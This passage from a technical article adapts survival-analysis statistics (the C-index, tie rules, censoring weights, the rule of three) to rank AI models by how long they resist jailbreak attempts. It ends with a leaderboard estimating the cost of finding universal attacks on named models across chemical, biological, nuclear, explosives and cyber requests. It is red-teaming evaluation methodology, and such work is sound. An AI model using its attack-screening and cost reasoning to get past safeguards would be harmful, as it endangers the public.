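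The limit can change the index considerably in real data. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, calculated the index for statistical models of five medical data sets, using first five years of follow-up and then all of it. They used a version that corrects for patients who leave a study early. In one data set the index was 81% at five years and 67% over the full 17 years. In another it rose from 61% to 64%. A C-index for AI models should therefore be published with its budget, and anyone comparing values from two tests should first cut both sets of data to the shorter budget.

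### How many models the index needs

If u out of k models are unbroken and all the failure times are different, the only pairs lost are those between two unbroken models. The share of pairs left is

1 − u(u − 1) / (k(k − 1))

The share of comparable pairs falls slowly at first as the number of unbroken models grows, but the mix of pairs changes sooner. In a large group with half the models unbroken, about three quarters of the pairs are still comparable. If 16 of 20 models are unbroken, 70 of the 190 pairs remain comparable, but 64 of them compare a broken model with an unbroken one and only six compare two broken models. The C-index then measures almost entirely whether the score separates the models that broke from those that didn't, and it makes little use of the failure times.

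The number of models limits the evidence more than the number of pairs does. If u of k models are unbroken, a random order scores 1.0 with probability u!/k!, because the broken models must be in exactly the right order while the unbroken ones can be in any order. For four models with two unbroken, that is 2/24, or one in twelve. The table gives this probability for several cases, along with the C-index that fewer than 5% of random orders would reach. The table assumes that no two models have the same risk score or failure time, and values marked "about" come from a normal approximation.

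| Models | Unbroken | Comparable pairs | Chance of 1.0 from a random order | C-index needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5 of 6 | 1 in 12 | none is enough |
| 6 | 5 | 5 of 15 | 1 in 6 | none is enough |
| 6 | 2 | 14 of 15 | 1 in 360 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 5 | 35 of 45 | 1 in 30,240 | about 0.77 |
| 20 | 16 | 70 of 190 | 1 in 116,280 | about 0.77 |
| 20 | 8 | 162 of 190 | practically zero | about 0.66 |

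With four models and two unbroken, even a perfect result is not convincing, and a random order scores 0.8 or better a quarter of the time. These thresholds are also lenient, because a risk score only has to beat a random order to meet them. Showing that one risk score is better than another takes more models.

The 162 pairs in the last row are not independent, because each model appears in up to 19 of them and one unusual result affects all of that model's pairs. The C-index of random orders therefore has a standard deviation of 0.092, more than twice the 0.039 that 162 independent pairs would give. In the six-model example, if A had failed on attempt 70 instead of attempt 4 and nothing else had changed, A would have failed after B, C and D despite its high score. The C-index would then have dropped from 0.923 to 9/13, or 0.692.

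Luck alone can move a model's first failure from attempt 4 to beyond attempt 69. A model with a constant 2% chance of failing per attempt has an 8% chance of failing within the first four attempts and a 25% chance of surviving the first 69. If two models have small constant hazards h₁ and h₂, the chance that the first fails before the second is about h₁/(h₁ + h₂). A model with twice the hazard of another therefore fails first only about two times in three, and one with ten times the hazard fails first about 91% of the time. Even a risk score that gave every model's exact hazard would have an average concordance index below 1.0, and well below it among models of similar strength. Timing each model on many requests and summarizing the times removes much of this noise, but allowing more attempts on a single request doesn't, because the count ends at the first failure.

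A simple check is to leave out one model at a time and recalculate the C-index. It becomes 1.0 without B or without D, 0.875 without A, and 0.889 without any one of the others. All of these are high, but reporting only the value for all six models, 0.923, would suggest more precision than six models can provide.

### From whole models to conversations

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have calculated the C-index with whole AI models as the units. One likely reason is that each study includes few models. Topol and Bogdanov and colleagues compare models by their survival curves, and Davidov and colleagues predict failure times for individual prompts.

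Talokar and colleagues use the Cox model, in which each predictor multiplies the hazard by a constant factor, to estimate how the attack's language changes the hazard relative to English. They give each harmful request its own baseline hazard, so the estimate comes only from comparisons within the same request, and unusually easy requests cannot distort it. A C-index for AI models could use the same restriction by counting a pair only when both models faced the same request.

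The fullest use of the C-index on language models is in a study by Li and colleagues, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It covers nine models and 36,951 conversation turns, on 700 questions in 39 academic subjects from elementary to professional level. Each conversation includes up to eight follow-up messages that question the model's answer, insult the model or claim expertise, among other tactics. The event is a wrong answer, which is not necessarily harmful. A model that gives in to pressure on a statistics question might still refuse every dangerous request, and the study has no data on whether the two weaknesses are correlated.

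Li and colleagues fitted several statistical models to 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The main predictors measure "drift", or how far the meaning of each message moves from the previous message and from the average of all earlier ones. The models also use message length, subject, difficulty, the identity of the language model and the sum of the shifts between consecutive messages. Besides the Cox model, the researchers tried accelerated failure time models, in which each predictor stretches or shrinks the time to failure by a constant factor, and a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees.

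| Statistical model | C-index | Integrated Brier score | Brier score, round 4 | Brier score, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, baseline | 0.861 | 0.344 | 0.366 | 0.446 |
| Accelerated failure time, Weibull | 0.874 | 0.180 | 0.267 | 0.027 |
| Accelerated failure time, log-logistic | 0.874 | 0.187 | 0.266 | 0.062 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 | 0.262 | 0.084 |

The Brier score at a given round is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a conversation is still correct and the outcome, counted as 1 if it is still correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and the integrated score is the average over the eight rounds. Predicting 50% for every conversation would always score 0.25. The baseline Cox model scores worse than that from round three onwards, which Li and colleagues attribute to overconfident predictions of survival. Its integrated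 Brier score is about 0.34, compared with about 0.18 for the best accelerated failure time models, even though its concordance index of 0.861 (86% of comparable pairs in the right order) is close to their 0.874.

The paper overstates the calibration of the accelerated failure time models by calling it exceptional. The Weibull version scores 0.255 at round three and 0.267 at round four, slightly worse than predicting 50% every time. Its average is low largely because of the final rounds, and the values for round eight are hard to believe. A log-normal version scores an almost perfect 0.000 there, after scoring 0.265 at round four. The paper doesn't explain this. It may be that the usual correction for censoring leaves out conversations censored at round eight, which would let a model score close to zero by predicting failure for every conversation. Without round eight, the Weibull model still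 does much better than the Cox model, averaging 0.202 against 0.329.

### What the figure of 0.874 covers

The conversations are pooled, so most comparable pairs differ in both model and question. If the nine language models contributed equally, about eight pairs in nine would involve two different models, usually with two different questions. A score could rank such a pair correctly by picking out the weaker model, the harder question or both, and the C-index of 0.874 doesn't separate these effects.

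A score based only on the difficulty of the request can reach a high C-index without distinguishing between models. Suppose an easy-to-exploit request breaks one model on attempt 2 and another on attempt 3, while a harder request breaks them on attempts 40 and 50. The score correctly orders all four pairs of an easy and a hard case. The other two pairs compare the models on the same request, so their scores are equal. With the common rule of half credit for equal scores, the C-index is 5/6, or 0.83.

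The outcome may also have leaked into the predictors. An accelerated failure time model needs one set of numbers per conversation, so Li and colleagues condensed the drift into conversation-level summaries. They do not state in their methods or appendices whether these summaries stop at the turn where the language model failed. If they do, the total drift partly reflects how long the conversation lasted. It adds one step per message, so a conversation that fails at round two has one step in its total and a conversation that lasts to round eight has seven. Most of the follow-up messages are fixed templates, which would tie the total even more closely to the number of turns. A statistical model could then predict long survival from a large total, and the C-index would be too high.

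Such a leak would also make total drift look protective, and the paper does report that more total drift went with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the language model. But it also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most total drift had a median survival of only 4.2 rounds, against 7.8 or more in the low-risk group. If the summaries stopped at failure, those conversations should have been among the longest. The two findings are hard to reconcile, so inflation of the C-index remains possible but unproven. Calculating each score only from messages before a fixed early round, then ranking the conversations still correct at that point, would settle whether the C-index is inflated.

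The size of the test set is also unclear. At no more than eight turns per conversation, 36,951 turns must come from more than 4,600 conversations, and a fifth of those would be over 900. But the paper's only count of test conversations is 140, a fifth of the 700 questions. With 140 conversations, each C-index would have a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The differences between 0.845, 0.861 and 0.874 are about as large as that error, although they are somewhat more certain than the values themselves because the statistical models are compared on the same conversations.

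### When the right order is enough

The gap between the two measures in Li and colleagues' results arises because the C-index uses only the order of the scores and so ignores calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed failure probabilities. Suppose the six risk scores from A to F are predicted chances of failing within 100 attempts. They add up to 3.1 expected failures, and four models failed. If the tester divides every score by ten, the prediction falls to 0.31 failures, which is far too low, but the C-index is still 0.923.

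Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers heavily overuse concordance measures and often choose them without asking whether they fit the purpose of the analysis. In a follow-up study, *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) reproduced three published analyses from outside medicine, none of which had reported a calibration check. One predicted hard drive failures and had a published C-index of 0.958. In the reproduction, its predicted risks were too low by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months and 2.1 points at 36 months. These errors, which no C-index could have revealed, are small in absolute terms but would matter to someone deciding how many spare drives to buy.

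Arguably, a ranking needs only the order. A buyer who will take the top model makes the same choice whether its predicted chance of failure is 1% or 10%, provided that the other models' chances are higher. Evidence from da Silva and Alvares partly supports this. They tested directly for ranking inversion, in which judging by the C-index alone would mislead about which model is better, and found no significant result. They also reran a simulation designed by Lillelund and colleagues in which the true failure times are known. In that simulation, informative censoring damaged the probabilities far more than the order. When stopping was strongly linked to the time of failure rather than random, the integrated Brier score rose from 0.090 to 0.245, while the C-index against the true times fell only from 0.634 to 0.609.

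A warning system can also work from the order of its predictions alone if its designers tune the alert threshold on earlier data. Li and colleagues built one from an accelerated failure time model. At each turn, it estimates the chance of a wrong answer within the next two turns and raises an alert if that chance exceeds a threshold chosen on the training data. It warned in advance of 76% of the 88 conversations that failed and raised a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that did not. If the predicted probabilities had all been too high by the same factor, the tuning would have raised the threshold to match.

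The reply fails when someone sets the threshold in advance. A developer might decide to release a model only if its chance of failing within 100 attempts is below 5%. A risk score with a C-index of 1.0 could rank every candidate correctly and still place all of them on the wrong side of that threshold. The ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough, since the safest of six weak models still comes first. For decisions like these, the tester has to compare predicted with observed failure rates, which takes many more than six cases.

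Hartman and Richards (2026), in *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models*, object to the C-index even as a measure of order because it gives every comparable pair the same weight. In many data sets most pairs have nearly equal risk, so an important new predictor may hardly change the index. They suggest estimating how the chance of a correct order grows with the gap d between two scores, using the curve e^(νd)/(1 + e^(νd)), where a larger ν means a more informative score. For scores from a correct Cox model, ν is 1, and a gap of 0.69 (twice the hazard) gives a two-thirds chance of the right order. Thirteen pairs from six models are too few to fit this curve reliably, but several hundred prompts or conversations could be enough.

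The C-index can also favor the wrong order. Blanche and colleagues prove that it is not generally proper for predicting failure within a fixed time, meaning that a wrong prediction can score better than the true one. Suppose model K has a 40% chance of failing on the first attempt and never fails after that, while model L never fails in the first 50 attempts but has a 60% chance of failing between attempts 51 and 100. L is the riskier model over 100 attempts. But K fails first 40% of the time, and L fails first only when K survives and L does not, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Over many repeated tests, a score that correctly gives L the higher risk has a C-index of 36/76, or 47%, while a score that wrongly gives K the higher risk has a C-index of 53%.

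Blanche and colleagues built a more extreme case, in which everyone has the same 63% risk by the chosen time. The true risk then has a C-index of 50%, because it is the same for everyone, while a misleading marker of early failure has one of 61.9%. They also show that the true risks always get the best possible C-index if the case with the higher hazard at one moment has the higher hazard at every moment. A Cox model with constant effects satisfies this condition, but testers cannot assume that it holds for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues found one model that tended to fail at the start and another with a marked weakness late in the run. In Li and colleagues' data, the effect of drift between consecutive messages changed over the rounds (p = 0.032), and so did the differences in how the language models responded to drift (p = 0.003).

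Blanche and colleagues recommend the time-dependent area under the curve (AUC) for questions about a fixed budget. It counts only pairs in which one case has failed by the chosen time and the other has not, and it is proper without any condition on the hazards. Four of the six models had failed by attempt 100 and two had not, which makes eight pairs, all in the right order, for an AUC of 1.0. At attempt 50, three had failed and three had not, and the score orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.889. The pair in the wrong order is again B and D. The AUC at attempt 50 treats a failure on attempt 4 the same as one on attempt 49, so it suits a tester who wants to know which models will survive 50 attempts, but one who wants to know which will break soonest still needs the C-index.

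## Handling ties and unequal budgets

In the six-model example, a spreadsheet shows equal times for B and C, and for E and F. B and C both failed on attempt 12, so they lasted equally long to the nearest attempt. E and F were never broken, so we don't know whether one would have lasted longer than the other.

Two models can also have the same risk score, or one can fail on the last attempt in the budget while another survives that attempt. The C-index needs a rule for each case.

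| Tie | Example | What the data show | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models fail at the same step | B and C, attempt 12 | Equal endurance on this clock | Leave the pair out |
| Two models have equal risk scores | B and D, if both score 0.5 | Who failed first, which the score didn't predict | Give half credit |
| One model fails on the last attempt, another survives it | D on attempt 100, E unbroken | D failed first | Count the pair |
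| Both models are unbroken | E and F | Nothing about their order | Leave the pair out |

The most serious mistake is treating two unbroken models as equally safe. Suppose one model has a 1 in 200 chance of failing at each attempt and another has a 1 in a million chance. If each model faces 100 attempts, there is about a 60% chance that neither fails, even though the first is 5,000 times as likely to fail at any given attempt.

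### Why attempts and turns produce ties

Ties are common because attempts and turns are whole numbers, often no larger than ten, whereas two models timed on a continuous clock almost never fail at the same moment. If every case has a 30% chance of failing per attempt and the budget is ten attempts, two cases fail on the same attempt 18% of the time. In ADVERSA, three of the four failed conversations ended in the first round, so three of the six pairs of failed conversations are tied. Another 55 of the 105 total pairs consist of two unbroken conversations, which leaves 47 comparable pairs.

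Medical data have far fewer ties. Sierra and colleagues used the records of 1,937 breast cancer patients from the METABRIC data set, in which 246 pairs of patients had equal times. Rounding every time to the nearest month raised the number to 7,150, still only 0.4% of all pairs. So experience from medicine that the tie rule hardly matters doesn't carry over to a test with ten attempts.

Risk scores tie when the scale is coarse. If a tester grades 20 models on a five-level scale and puts four in each level, 30 of the 190 pairs have equal scores.

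### Credit for tied scores

Sierra and colleagues give a general formula with one weight for tied times and another for tied scores. In slightly simplified notation, it is

C-index = Σ (a + w_o × b) × (c + w_p × d) / Σ (a + w_o × b)

The sums run over every pair of models i and j, taken in both orders. Each of the four letters is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if not:

- a: model i failed before the recorded time of model j.
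- b: model i failed on the same attempt at which the test of model j ended without a failure.
- c: model i has the higher risk score.
- d: the two risk scores are equal.

The weight w_o is 1 if the tester wants to count pairs described by b, and 0 otherwise. The weight w_p is the credit for equal scores, usually 0.5 or 0. If two models fail on the same attempt, or if both are unbroken, then a = b = 0 and the pair does not enter the formula.

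If D's risk score were 0.5 instead of 0.6, it would tie with B's. Of the 13 comparable pairs, 12 would then be in the right order, none would be in the wrong order, and one (B and D) would be tied.

| Rule for B and D | Calculation | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Half credit (w_p = 0.5) | 12.5/13 | 0.962 |
| No credit (w_p = 0) | 12/13 | 0.923 |
| Drop the pair | 12/12 | 1.000 |

No value of w_p gives the last result, because the formula keeps the pair in the denominator. But some software drops such pairs, and a reader who sees only "C-index = 1.0" cannot tell that the score did not separate two models with very different endurance.

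Half credit is the best default for pairs with tied scores. *Concordance* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2024), the guide to the most widely used R function for computing concordance, supports this with a thought experiment. Someone has to say which of two cases will fail first and flips a coin when unable to decide. Over many tied pairs, the coin is right half the time. With half credit, a score that is the same for every model therefore gets a concordance of 0.5, as a useless score should. With no credit, it would get 0, the same as a score that is always wrong. If tied pairs were dropped, its concordance would be undefined because no pairs would remain.

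Dropping ties also favors scores that leave many pairs tied. Suppose a score gives A 0.9 and each of the other five models 0.5. It orders the five pairs that include A correctly and ties the other eight. Its C-index is 1.0 if the tester drops the ties, 0.692 if ties get half credit and 0.385 if they get none.

Half credit for ties lowers the highest index a coarse scale can reach. With 20 models in five equal levels and no ties in the failure times, even a flawless grading cannot exceed 175/190, or 0.921, so a value of 0.90 is close to the best possible. When ties are numerous, Sierra and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which here means calculating the index under more than one rule and publishing all the results.

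### A failure on the last attempt

If D's score stays at 0.5 but it fails on attempt 100 instead of attempt 60, a program that uses only the recorded numbers reads 100 for D, E and F.

If w_o is 1, D counts as failing before E and F, both pairs are in the right order, and the C-index is still 12.5/13, or 0.962. If w_o is 0, those two pairs are dropped and the C-index is 10.5/11, or 0.955. The difference is small here but grows when the budget is short. If three of 20 models fail on the tenth and last attempt and eight are unbroken, setting w_o to 0 discards 24 pairs even though the data show which model failed first.

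Therneau and Atkinson count such pairs because a patient censored on day 100 was still alive then and must have died later. The same reasoning applies to attempts if the last attempt was completed. If an outage cuts off attempt 100 before the model answers, the tester should record the model as unbroken after 99 attempts.

Some software requires the first failure to come strictly earlier, as do the R package survC1 and the formula in the documentation of TorchSurv, a Python package. A simple remedy is to add half a step to the recorded time of every unbroken model. E and F then get 100.5, so D's failure comes strictly before their recorded times, and the order of all the other pairs stays the same.

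### What R and Python packages do by default

Sierra and colleagues examined ten functions in nine packages. All ten give some credit for tied scores by default, usually half. For instance, scikit-survival's *sksurv.metrics.concordance_index_censored* adds 0.5 for each pair with tied scores. The defaults differ more for tied times and early stopping. The table's second-to-last column refers to weights that correct for tests stopping at different times.

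| Function | Last-attempt failure against an unbroken model | Two failures at the same step | Weights for early stopping | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| survival, `concordance` (R) | Counts | Left out | Off | Has an optional time limit |
| Hmisc, `rcorr.cens` (R) | Counts | Left out | None | `outx=TRUE` drops tied scores |
| SurvMetrics, `Cindex` (R) | Counts, with half credit even for the wrong order | Half credit | None | |
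| survC1, `Est.Cval` (R) | Left out | Left out | On | Requires a time limit |
| pec, `cindex` (R) | Counts | Counts | On | Time limit is the last observed failure |
| lifelines (Python) | Counts | Left out | None | |
| scikit-survival, `concordance_index_censored` (Python) | Counts | Left out | None | |
| scikit-survival, `concordance_index_ipcw` (Python) | Counts | Left out | On | No time limit |
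| pysurvival (Python) | Counts | Left out | On | Offers no time limit |
| pycox, `concordance_td` (Python) | Counts | Half credit, or full if the predictions also tie | None | Needs predicted survival curves |

The main text of the survey names SurvMetrics as the only package that counts pairs of failures at the same step, but its supplementary tables show that pec and pycox do too. Counting the pair B and C once, with half credit, would lower the C-index in the example from 12.5/13 (0.962) to 13/14 (0.929).

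An option to "include ties" can raise the C-index in one software package and lower it in another. When Sierra and colleagues rounded the patients' ages to create tied scores, including the ties raised the C-index in pycox and lowered it slightly in Hmisc. With the option off, pycox gives tied pairs no credit, so giving them half credit raises the C-index. Hmisc instead drops the pairs, so including them at half credit pulls a C-index above 0.5 downwards.

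Several other defaults can mislead a safety tester:

- **Direction:** R's `concordance` assumes that a higher number predicts longer survival. With a risk score entered by hand, the user has to add `reverse=TRUE`. Without it, the example gives 0.038 instead of 0.962.
- **Hidden reversals:** pysurvival reports the larger of C and 1 − C, so a score that puts every pair in the wrong order gets a perfect 1.0.
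- **Nearly equal scores:** scikit-survival treats risk scores as tied if they differ by no more than 0.00000001. That would merge failure chances of one and five in a billion. Taking logarithms first keeps them apart without changing their order.
- **Nearly equal times:** Computers store most decimals inexactly, so three attempts at $0.10 may add up to slightly more than $0.30. According to R Documentation's *Compute the concordance statistic for data or a model*, the R function corrects for such rounding errors. Recording whole cents avoids the problem in any package.

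The six models, with D failing on attempt 100, also provide a quick test of an unweighted concordance function. If the function returns 0.962, it gives half credit for tied scores and handles the last attempt correctly. A result of 0.955 means that it omits the pairs D–E and D–F, and 0.929 means that it counts the pair B–C.

### When the choice of software changes the order

Sierra and colleagues used the breast cancer data to compare five methods of predicting survival, from the Cox model to neural networks. The table shows two of the ways they scored the same predictions, with tied times left out. Each method's rank is in brackets.

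| Prediction method | pec, with a limit of ten years | pycox |
|---|---|---|
| Cox-Time | 0.6411 (1) | 0.6492 (3) |
| DeepSurv | 0.6401 (2) | 0.6340 (4) |
| Random survival forest | 0.6395 (3) | 0.6587 (2) |
| Cox model | 0.6346 (4) | 0.6317 (5) |
| DeepHit | 0.5912 (5) | 0.6601 (1) |

DeepHit, a neural network, comes last in the pec column and first in the pycox column. The two packages measure different things. For pec, the researchers reduced each patient's predicted survival curve to one number, the restricted mean survival time. pycox compares two patients' predicted curves at the time the first of them died, and DeepHit's training rewards predictions that are in the right order by that measure. DeepHit's lead over the random survival forest in the pycox column is also far smaller than the margin of error. Ties don't explain the reversal, because including the tied times changed no value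 by more than 0.0014 and left both orders the same, even after rounding to whole months.

This choice arises when the prediction is a whole curve and two models' curves cross, for instance because one model tends to fail early and the other late. A tester with one fixed risk score per model doesn't face it. Sierra and colleagues recommend the restricted mean, with a limit chosen in advance. The main alternative, a sum of the logarithms of the survival probabilities, became unstable when those probabilities were close to zero.

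In 2022, Raphael Sonabend and colleagues warned against "C-hacking", or picking the version of the index that makes one's own method look best. Ties make this easy on a small set of AI models. For the six models with D at 0.5, a developer could report 0.923, 0.929, 0.962 or 1.000 without any arithmetic error. The protocol should therefore specify the rule and the function before testing begins, and the same function should be used for every risk score in a comparison.

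### Uno's weights

Harrell's formula leaves out pairs in which one test stopped before the other model failed. *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models* explains that this omission biases the index even when the stopping time is unrelated to how long a model would have lasted. Pairs with a late first failure are the most likely to be left out, so early failures have too much influence.

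Hajime Uno and colleagues proposed a correction in 2011. Let G(t) be the probability that a test is still allowed to run at step t, ignoring failures. A pair whose first failure comes at step t is comparable only if both tests could run that long, which has probability G(t)². Each observed pair therefore stands for 1/G(t)² pairs, and Uno's formula gives it that weight. The method is called inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW).

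If every model has the same budget of 100 attempts, a test ends before attempt 100 only if the model is broken. G(t) is then 1 throughout, so every weight is 1 and Uno's index equals Harrell's. The weights also cannot separate E from F, because they only change how much comparable pairs count, and E and F are not a comparable pair.

Even then, Therneau and Atkinson point out that the weight for a failure on the last attempt must use the value of G just before the failure, which is still 1. Just after attempt 100, G is zero, which would make the weight infinite. Sierra and colleagues report that pec and scikit-survival use the value at the failure time itself, at least in part. Recording unbroken models at 100.5 avoids this problem too. Uno's formula also excludes a failure exactly at its time limit, so a limit of 100 would discard D's failure on attempt 100.

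### Tests of different lengths

The weights do matter when budgets are unequal. Suppose a tester has eight models and randomly assigns four to get 50 attempts each and four to get 100. In the short tests, one model fails on attempt 10 and three are unbroken. In the long tests, three models fail, on attempts 20, 80 and 90, and one is unbroken.

| First failure in the pair | Comparable pairs | G just before | Weight | Weighted pairs |
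|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Attempt 20 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Attempt 80 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Attempt 90 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | | | 25 |

If a risk score gets all 13 early pairs right but two of the three late pairs wrong, Harrell's index is 14/16, or 0.875, and Uno's weighted index is 17/25, or 0.68. Uno's is a fairer estimate of how the score would do if every test ran to 100 attempts, but it depends heavily on the three late pairs, each of which moves it by 0.16.

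Sierra and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with 1,000 patients each. When many patients left early, the weighted index was closer to the true value on average but varied more between simulations. The weights can also become extreme. If only a tenth of the tests are still running, each pair gets a weight of 100. A time limit prevents this, but scikit-survival's *sksurv.metrics.concordance_index_ipcw* sets none by default. With a limit of ten years, weighting made little difference to the breast cancer results.

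In practice the correction is often small. According to Therneau and Atkinson, it matters only when many cases leave the study while others are still failing and a predictor's effect changes over time. They looked at eight medical data sets and picked the one where they expected the largest difference. There, the correction lowered the index from 0.823 to 0.805.

There is no agreed standard for estimating G. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* (Prince, Bommert and colleagues, 2025) describes considerable disagreement over whether to use the data that trained the prediction model or the data that test it. A safety tester who randomly assigns half the models 50 attempts and the other half 100 doesn't have to estimate G, because it is known to be 0.5 between attempts 51 and 100.

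All this assumes that the length of a test is unrelated to the model's robustness. If the tester had given shorter tests to the models that seemed sturdiest, the weights would use the failures on attempts 80 and 90 to represent models that might have lasted much longer. This is called informative censoring. Weighting of this kind doesn't correct for it, and it can't be ruled out from the data. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (Kim, Lai and Zhang, 2026) notes that the true survival probabilities can't be recovered without an assumption about how censoring and failure are related.

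Weighting also doesn't show what would happen after the longest test. *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data* explains that Uno's index is fully independent of the censoring pattern only if follow-up lasts until every case has failed. Otherwise, the index tends to be higher than it would be with complete follow-up, because the cases still unbroken late in a study are more alike and harder to rank.

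As when comparing two separate tests, the safest first step is to cut all the data to the shortest budget. For the eight models, the tester ignores everything after attempt 50. The 13 early pairs remain, each with a weight of 1, and the tester needs no assumption about why the other tests ran longer. However, the failures on attempts 80 and 90 no longer count as failures. The tester can then report a weighted index up to attempt 100 beside the simpler figure.

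### Publishing a partial order

Suppose model X is unbroken when its test ends after 50 attempts, and model Y fails on attempt 80. Their order is unknown, so the pair is not comparable. Sorting by the recorded number would put X below Y only because X's test was shorter. Listing all unbroken models first would put X above Y, but a developer could then get to the top by allowing only one attempt.

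Two more models show why a shared rank doesn't solve this. V fails on attempt 30, and W is unbroken after 100.

| Model | Result | Possible places (1 = lasts longest) |
|---|---|---|
| W | Unbroken after 100 | 1 or 2 |
| X | Unbroken after 50 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Y | Failed on attempt 80 | 2 or 3 |
| V | Failed on attempt 30 | 4 |

The order of X and W is unknown, and so is the order of X and Y. Giving X the same rank as both would also tie W with Y, but W outlasted Y. The result is therefore a partial order, which here ranks four of the six pairs and leaves the other two open. An easy way to publish it is to give each model a range of places, as in the table.

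With equal budgets, shared ranks are enough as long as the label gives the reason. The six models would rank as follows, from longest to shortest time to failure: E and F (unbroken after 100 attempts, order unknown); D; B and C (both failed on attempt 12); A.

The C-index needs a similar note. Naming the software is useful but not sufficient. *Leveraging single-cell foundation models for accurate survival outcome prediction* gives the exact version of each package, lifelines 0.30.0 and survcomp 1.36.1, and states that pairs with tied survival times got half credit. According to Sierra and colleagues' tables, lifelines gives half credit to tied scores and leaves out two failures at the same time. A reader can avoid such doubts if the tester publishes the number of pairs of each kind, which R's `concordance` prints by default. For the six models, with D at 0.5 and failing on attempt 60, a complete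 statement would be:

"The C-index was 0.962, with a budget of 100 attempts for every model. Of the 15 pairs of models, 13 were comparable. Twelve of these were in the right order, none were in the wrong order, and one had equal risk scores and received half credit. We left out one pair in which both models failed on the same attempt and one pair in which neither model was broken. A failure on attempt 100 would have counted as earlier than no failure. We calculated the C-index without weights in R, using version 3.7-0 of the survival package."

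## Comparing models that were never broken

A shared rank doesn't help a buyer choose between E and F. Both models survived 100 attempts, which puts the same limit on how often each can fail.

### What zero failures show

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each attempt, independently of every other attempt. It then survives n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

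(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher failure rate, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The rule gives 3% for 100 attempts, where the exact answer is 2.95%, and 30% for ten attempts, where the exact answer is 25.9%.

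With 95% confidence, E and F each fail on between 0% and 3% of attempts. The data don't show where in that range either model lies.

Raising the budget narrows the range slowly. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, and a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of breaking it. In the table, model M fails at that rate and model N fails on average once in 10,000 attempts.

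| Attempts on each model | M fails first | N fails first | Both unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 6% | 33% |
| 3,000 | 88% | 9% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 9% | under 0.1% |

N is ten times as safe as M, yet a third of tests with 1,000 attempts per model would end in a tie because neither was broken. The tester needs about 3/(p₁ + p₂) attempts on each model, or about 2,700 here, for a 95% chance of breaking at least one. Making many more attempts would hardly improve the ranking, because N would still fail before M 9% of the time by chance.

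A tester who doesn't know the failure rates can base the budget on the lowest rate that matters. If one failure in 10,000 attempts would be unacceptable, the budget has to be about 30,000 attempts.

The bound from the rule of three also depends on how many different requests the attempts cover. If 1,000 attempts consist of ten requests sent 100 times each, the bound of 0.3% applies to the average failure rate on those ten requests. The tester has only ten results from which to generalize to other requests, so up to 26% of all such requests might break the model. A judge that misses 23.6% of failures, as FAR.AI's did, raises the bound from 3/n to about 3.9/n.

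### A tie in dollars

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard (Timm and colleagues, July 2026) handles the same kind of tie by comparing four leading models on the estimated cost of finding a universal attack. An attack is universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field. The researchers tested each model with 1,000 random and 500 expert attacks, built from 67 simpler techniques that allow more than 100 million valid combinations. Every attack was a fixed script, because methods that adapt to the model's answers would have cost too much to run at scale.

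The full set has 360 requests, 72 in each of five fields, and the two screening stages described earlier removed most attacks before they reached it. The first screen used eight requests per field, so testing the 1,500 attacks took 60,000 attempts per model instead of 540,000. This screen rejects few effective attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing, which requires success on four of the eight.

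Grok 4.5 was broken by 448 universal attacks and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 249. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken by any, and neither were the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which FAR.AI had tested two weeks earlier. The table shows the estimated cost of finding one universal attack by random search.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
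| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14.2k | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14.2k | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14.2k | over $14.2k | over $14.2k | over $14.2k | over $14.2k |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14.2k | over $14.2k | over $14.2k | over $14.2k | over $14.2k |

In four of the five fields, five of the six pairs of models are comparable, all except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In these fields, Grok always breaks before Gemini. In biology, none of the four models was broken, so no pair is comparable. Across the five fields, 20 of the 30 pairs therefore have an observed order.

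Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their calculation and found the same order each time. For instance, with screens of 0 to 30 requests, the median cost ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini, but Grok's was lower at every setting. These checks can't rank the two unbroken models against each other, because both have the same floor each time.

### How the cost formula works

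The formula describes an attacker who tries attacks in random order, tests each one on a few requests, and pays for a longer test only if the attack looks promising. The attacker stops at the first attack that passes both. The expected cost is

cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried × duplication factor

- **Attempts per attack** is 8 + s × 95, where s is the average chance of passing the eight-request screen. An attack that passes gets another 95 attempts, making 103 in all. That is enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger.
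- **Attacks tried** is the number of attacks in the pool divided by the sum of their chances of passing both tests.
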